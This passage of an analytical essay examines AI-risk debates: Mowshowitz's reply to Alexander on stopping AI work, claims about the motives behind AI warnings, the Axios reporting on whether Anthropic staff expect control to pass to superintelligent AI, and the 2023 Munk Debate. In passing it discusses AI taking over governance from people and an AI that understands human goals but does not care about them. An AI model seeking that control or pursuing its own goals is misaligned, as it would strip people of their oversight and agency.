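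| Belief | Direction | Speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI will do more and more of the work of building AI | It will do most of it within a few years and greatly speed up progress |
| Superintelligence | AI will become more capable than people at many things | It will soon far exceed the best humans at virtually every mental task |
| Transformation | AI will change how people live | A century of technological progress may happen in a decade |

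Williams is sceptical of the claims in the right-hand column. He thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that predicting the largest and fastest change in history is an extraordinary claim. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't count against the claims in the middle column, and aren't conclusive against those in the right-hand one. He also concedes that many critics have a poor record. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

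Williams's other example is less one-sided than he suggests. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the technology but say that Kokotajlo mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he admitted to one of them on a podcast. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict the direction of AI's abilities but not of its effects, so it is worth asking about the two separately.

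Williams counts Pinker and Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics. Narayanan fits the table easily, although he and Kapoor tell readers not to think of them as AI sceptics. Pinker is harder to place because he argues that intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms, so he may doubt that "superintelligence" describes a direction in which anything could move. An interviewer could still use the table to ask him whether he would accept the claim about superintelligence if it allowed 200 years.

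None of the three beliefs refers to catastrophe. Ben could accept all six claims and still think the machines will do as their makers intend. The distinction is most useful for people like Ana, who doubt the first step of the argument, and for anyone who has mistaken Ben's view for hers.

### Listing an ally's claims before answering them

People concerned about AI risk also misread each other. In the autumn of 2026, Alexander criticised a strategy he named SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under SURA, companies and countries that take the danger seriously must stop building advanced AI even if their rivals carry on, and worried employees should resign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is also concerned about AI risk, replied on 2 November in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He quotes Alexander's definition, sets out Alexander's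 case in seven numbered claims, and answers them under the same numbers.

As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander thinks a worldwide pause is the best plan but probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks, humanity's chances would depend largely on whether the leading companies employ people who care about safety. Telling those people to leave would sacrifice that fallback for, at best, a slightly better chance of a pause.

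The numbering makes it easy to see where the two men differ, and they differ much less than Mowshowitz's title suggests. He accepts the second claim, that a pause is best but unlikely, and calls it Alexander's strongest point. He accepts the first in general, but thinks many of the actions help both plans. His main disagreement is over small steps. He grants that the fallback would suffer if everyone who worried about safety quit tomorrow, but he expects that moderate pressure to stop would do more good than harm.

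Mowshowitz calls the list his "ITT summary", after the ideological Turing test, though only people who share Alexander's view could say whether it passes. He mostly avoids quoting the essay, on the grounds that his readers have probably read it. The fourth claim is that SURA "torches" the fallback, and readers have to open the original to find out whose word "torches" is. Still, anyone who thinks he has misstated a claim can cite its number, which is much better than objecting to his tone.

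Alexander shows how someone can believe the argument and still not want a particular company to stop, because they expect a more careless rival to carry on. This is also a reply to the sceptic in Trötzmüller's interviews who doubted the sincerity of people who weren't calling for a ban.

### Accusations of motive

Mowshowitz assumed that Alexander meant what he wrote. Others in the same months asked who was funding the warnings about AI. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to coordinate on slowing AI progress, critics said the warnings were a corporate scheme. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this charge. The first is that companies are advertising their products, since an AI that could kill everyone could presumably do office work. The second is that they are distracting people from present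 harms such as plagiarism. The third is that they want governments to license a few well-connected firms and ban the rest.

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". His evidence includes the survey of mostly academic researchers and people who risked large sums. Kokotajlo, for example, could have lost $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate.

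This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the worry to sell anything. It is weaker evidence against the third story, because a person can sincerely think his product is dangerous and also favour rules that suit his company. Alexander's list of worried former employees is also probably unrepresentative, since someone who leaves an AI company unworried about extinction has little reason to say so publicly.

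Some critics attack the company's allies instead. In the headline *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI*, Bolt (2026) objects to the people who would do the policing. A reader could share that distrust and still accept every premise about AI.

Tyler Johnston made the opposite accusation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, found dozens of accounts attacking AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Posts using each line spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the traffic to accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups. He concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings, and that some of the most active critics have no known ties to the industry.

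The spike is poor evidence of coordination. By Johnston's count, people had viewed Coxon's thread 173 million times, and a thread that popular would provoke critics whether or not anyone organised them. Johnston also selected the accounts because they promoted the backlash, so his sample can't show how common industry ties are among sceptics in general. One of the nine lines of attack he identifies is that existing liability law can take the place of new regulation. That is a real policy position, close to one of Pinker's proposed safeguards, and its merits don't depend on whether a lobbyist has repeated it.

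Motive matters when people have to take someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a company's unreleased model is dangerous, and the company then warns that it is. If companies give such warnings 90% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false, your estimate should rise to 50%. But if warnings are good publicity, and companies give them 60% of the time even when they are false, your estimate should rise only to about 14%. The same reasoning applies to a company that says its model is safe.

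A writer's motive matters much less when you can check the steps of the argument yourself, though a known interest in the conclusion is still a good reason to look for evidence the writer may have left out. Giving up money, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, shows that people believe what they say, but sincere people are often wrong.

A motive can also be part of a real objection. If an executive would go on calling AI safe whatever the tests showed, his crux is something other than evidence about AI. But outsiders can rarely establish this. Alexander and Johnston mostly show that a motive is absent or available, which does not show what would change anyone's mind. Yampolskiy had the same difficulty when he explained scepticism by its causes.

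### Whether Amodei wants AI in control

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported on a view it called common inside Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the company's discussions, who said some employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She connected this view to Amodei through his past remarks.

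| Subject | Amodei's remark, as Mills reports it | How close it comes to AI governing people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (February 2026) | In "life-critical" cases people will want to turn decisions over to AI | It concerns particular decisions |
| Defence (February 2026) | Democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | It is a reluctant exception |
| Research (2024) | AIs will lead research teams and give humans orders | It is a prediction about one kind of work |
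| The economy (2024) | AIs might distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people | It is the closest, but he offered it as one possibility |

Mills also reported that Amodei sees many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than a machine would, and that Anthropic says it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. But the article's headline was about "surrendering human free will", a phrase that appears in none of the quoted remarks. It comes from the critics' prediction of where handing over some decisions would lead.

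Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed this. He also said that nobody who had read him carefully could think he did (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026, a reprint of a longer Axios report). He called handing governance to AI a terrible idea, but distinguished it from letting AI finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

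The interview that supplied the "life-critical" remark contains support for him. In the transcript published as StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), he hopes AI could make courts more consistent but says it shouldn't replace judges or the Supreme Court. Mills didn't mention this, although it bears more directly on government than anything she quoted.

News reports disagree about whether he addressed his earlier remarks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says that he did not. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) says that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight. Both could be right if he cited the passages that supported him and did not address the ones Mills had chosen. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting.

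His denial also covers only his own beliefs. Mills's sources were talking about his employees, and his essays are no evidence of what those employees tell each other. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence than either side's assurances. It would need separate questions about whether people *will* hand over control and whether they *should*. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that people who work on AI safety extraordinarily commonly expect a handover, but don't always think it is good. Someone who dreads a handover and someone who looks forward to it could appear in her article to hold the same view.

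The rival executives hadn't named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. By Castro's account, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used. Amodei then did to his rivals what he thought Axios had done to him when he accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", which is a claim about their motives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

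The distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but many important decisions fall between the two. An AI that allocates hospital beds is performing a task but also deciding who gets treatment. It would help to ask both Amodei and Altman which decisions they would let an AI make without a human's approval, who could overrule it, and whether people could take the power back after ten years of relying on it. The AI 2027 group had already partly answered these questions in its footnote by saying what people would have to show about a system first.

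### The Munk Debate

The best-known staged debate on the subject took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The organisers' final count was 64% to 36%. They declared the opponents the winners for gaining 4 points, a figure Global Nerdy also reports. The published percentages show a gain of 3 points, presumably because of rounding. Karl von Wendt, a concerned writer who analysed the debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, had seen 61% to 39% in the video. The voting system had broken down, so the organisers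 collected the final votes by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. A shift of 3 or 4 points could easily come from differences in who replied.

Even a perfect count of the votes would have shown little about what anyone believed. The motion gives no date or probability, so a person who saw a 1% risk could have voted either way. It is also unclear whether a danger that people will probably deal with counts as a threat. LeCun expected people to deal with the danger, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would deal with it.

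The two opponents of the motion didn't agree with each other either. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and that engineers would make it docile, while Mitchell thought it wasn't possible in that time. Their positions are close to Ben's and Ana's, and a listener persuaded by either would have voted against the motion. Von Wendt suspected that the difference helped them, because Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look moderate. He suggested that the concerned side copy this by pairing Bengio with someone like Yudkowsky. This is advice for winning over an audience, and following it would not teach either side anything about the other.

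The format also let premises go unanswered, which fits Pinker's complaint that staged debates reward put-downs. One commenter recalled Mitchell saying that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals. By the commenter's account, her opponents didn't give the usual reply, that the AI might understand the goals but not care about them, or ask whether that changed her view. Von Wendt later speculated that Mitchell might think an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous. He also wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or due to his job at Meta.

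Von Wendt did correct one misreading, of Bengio, who was on his own side. His table of the debaters' positions had listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50%. Bengio commented that the figure was an estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would arrive, and that he had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands. Von Wendt thanked him and changed the table.
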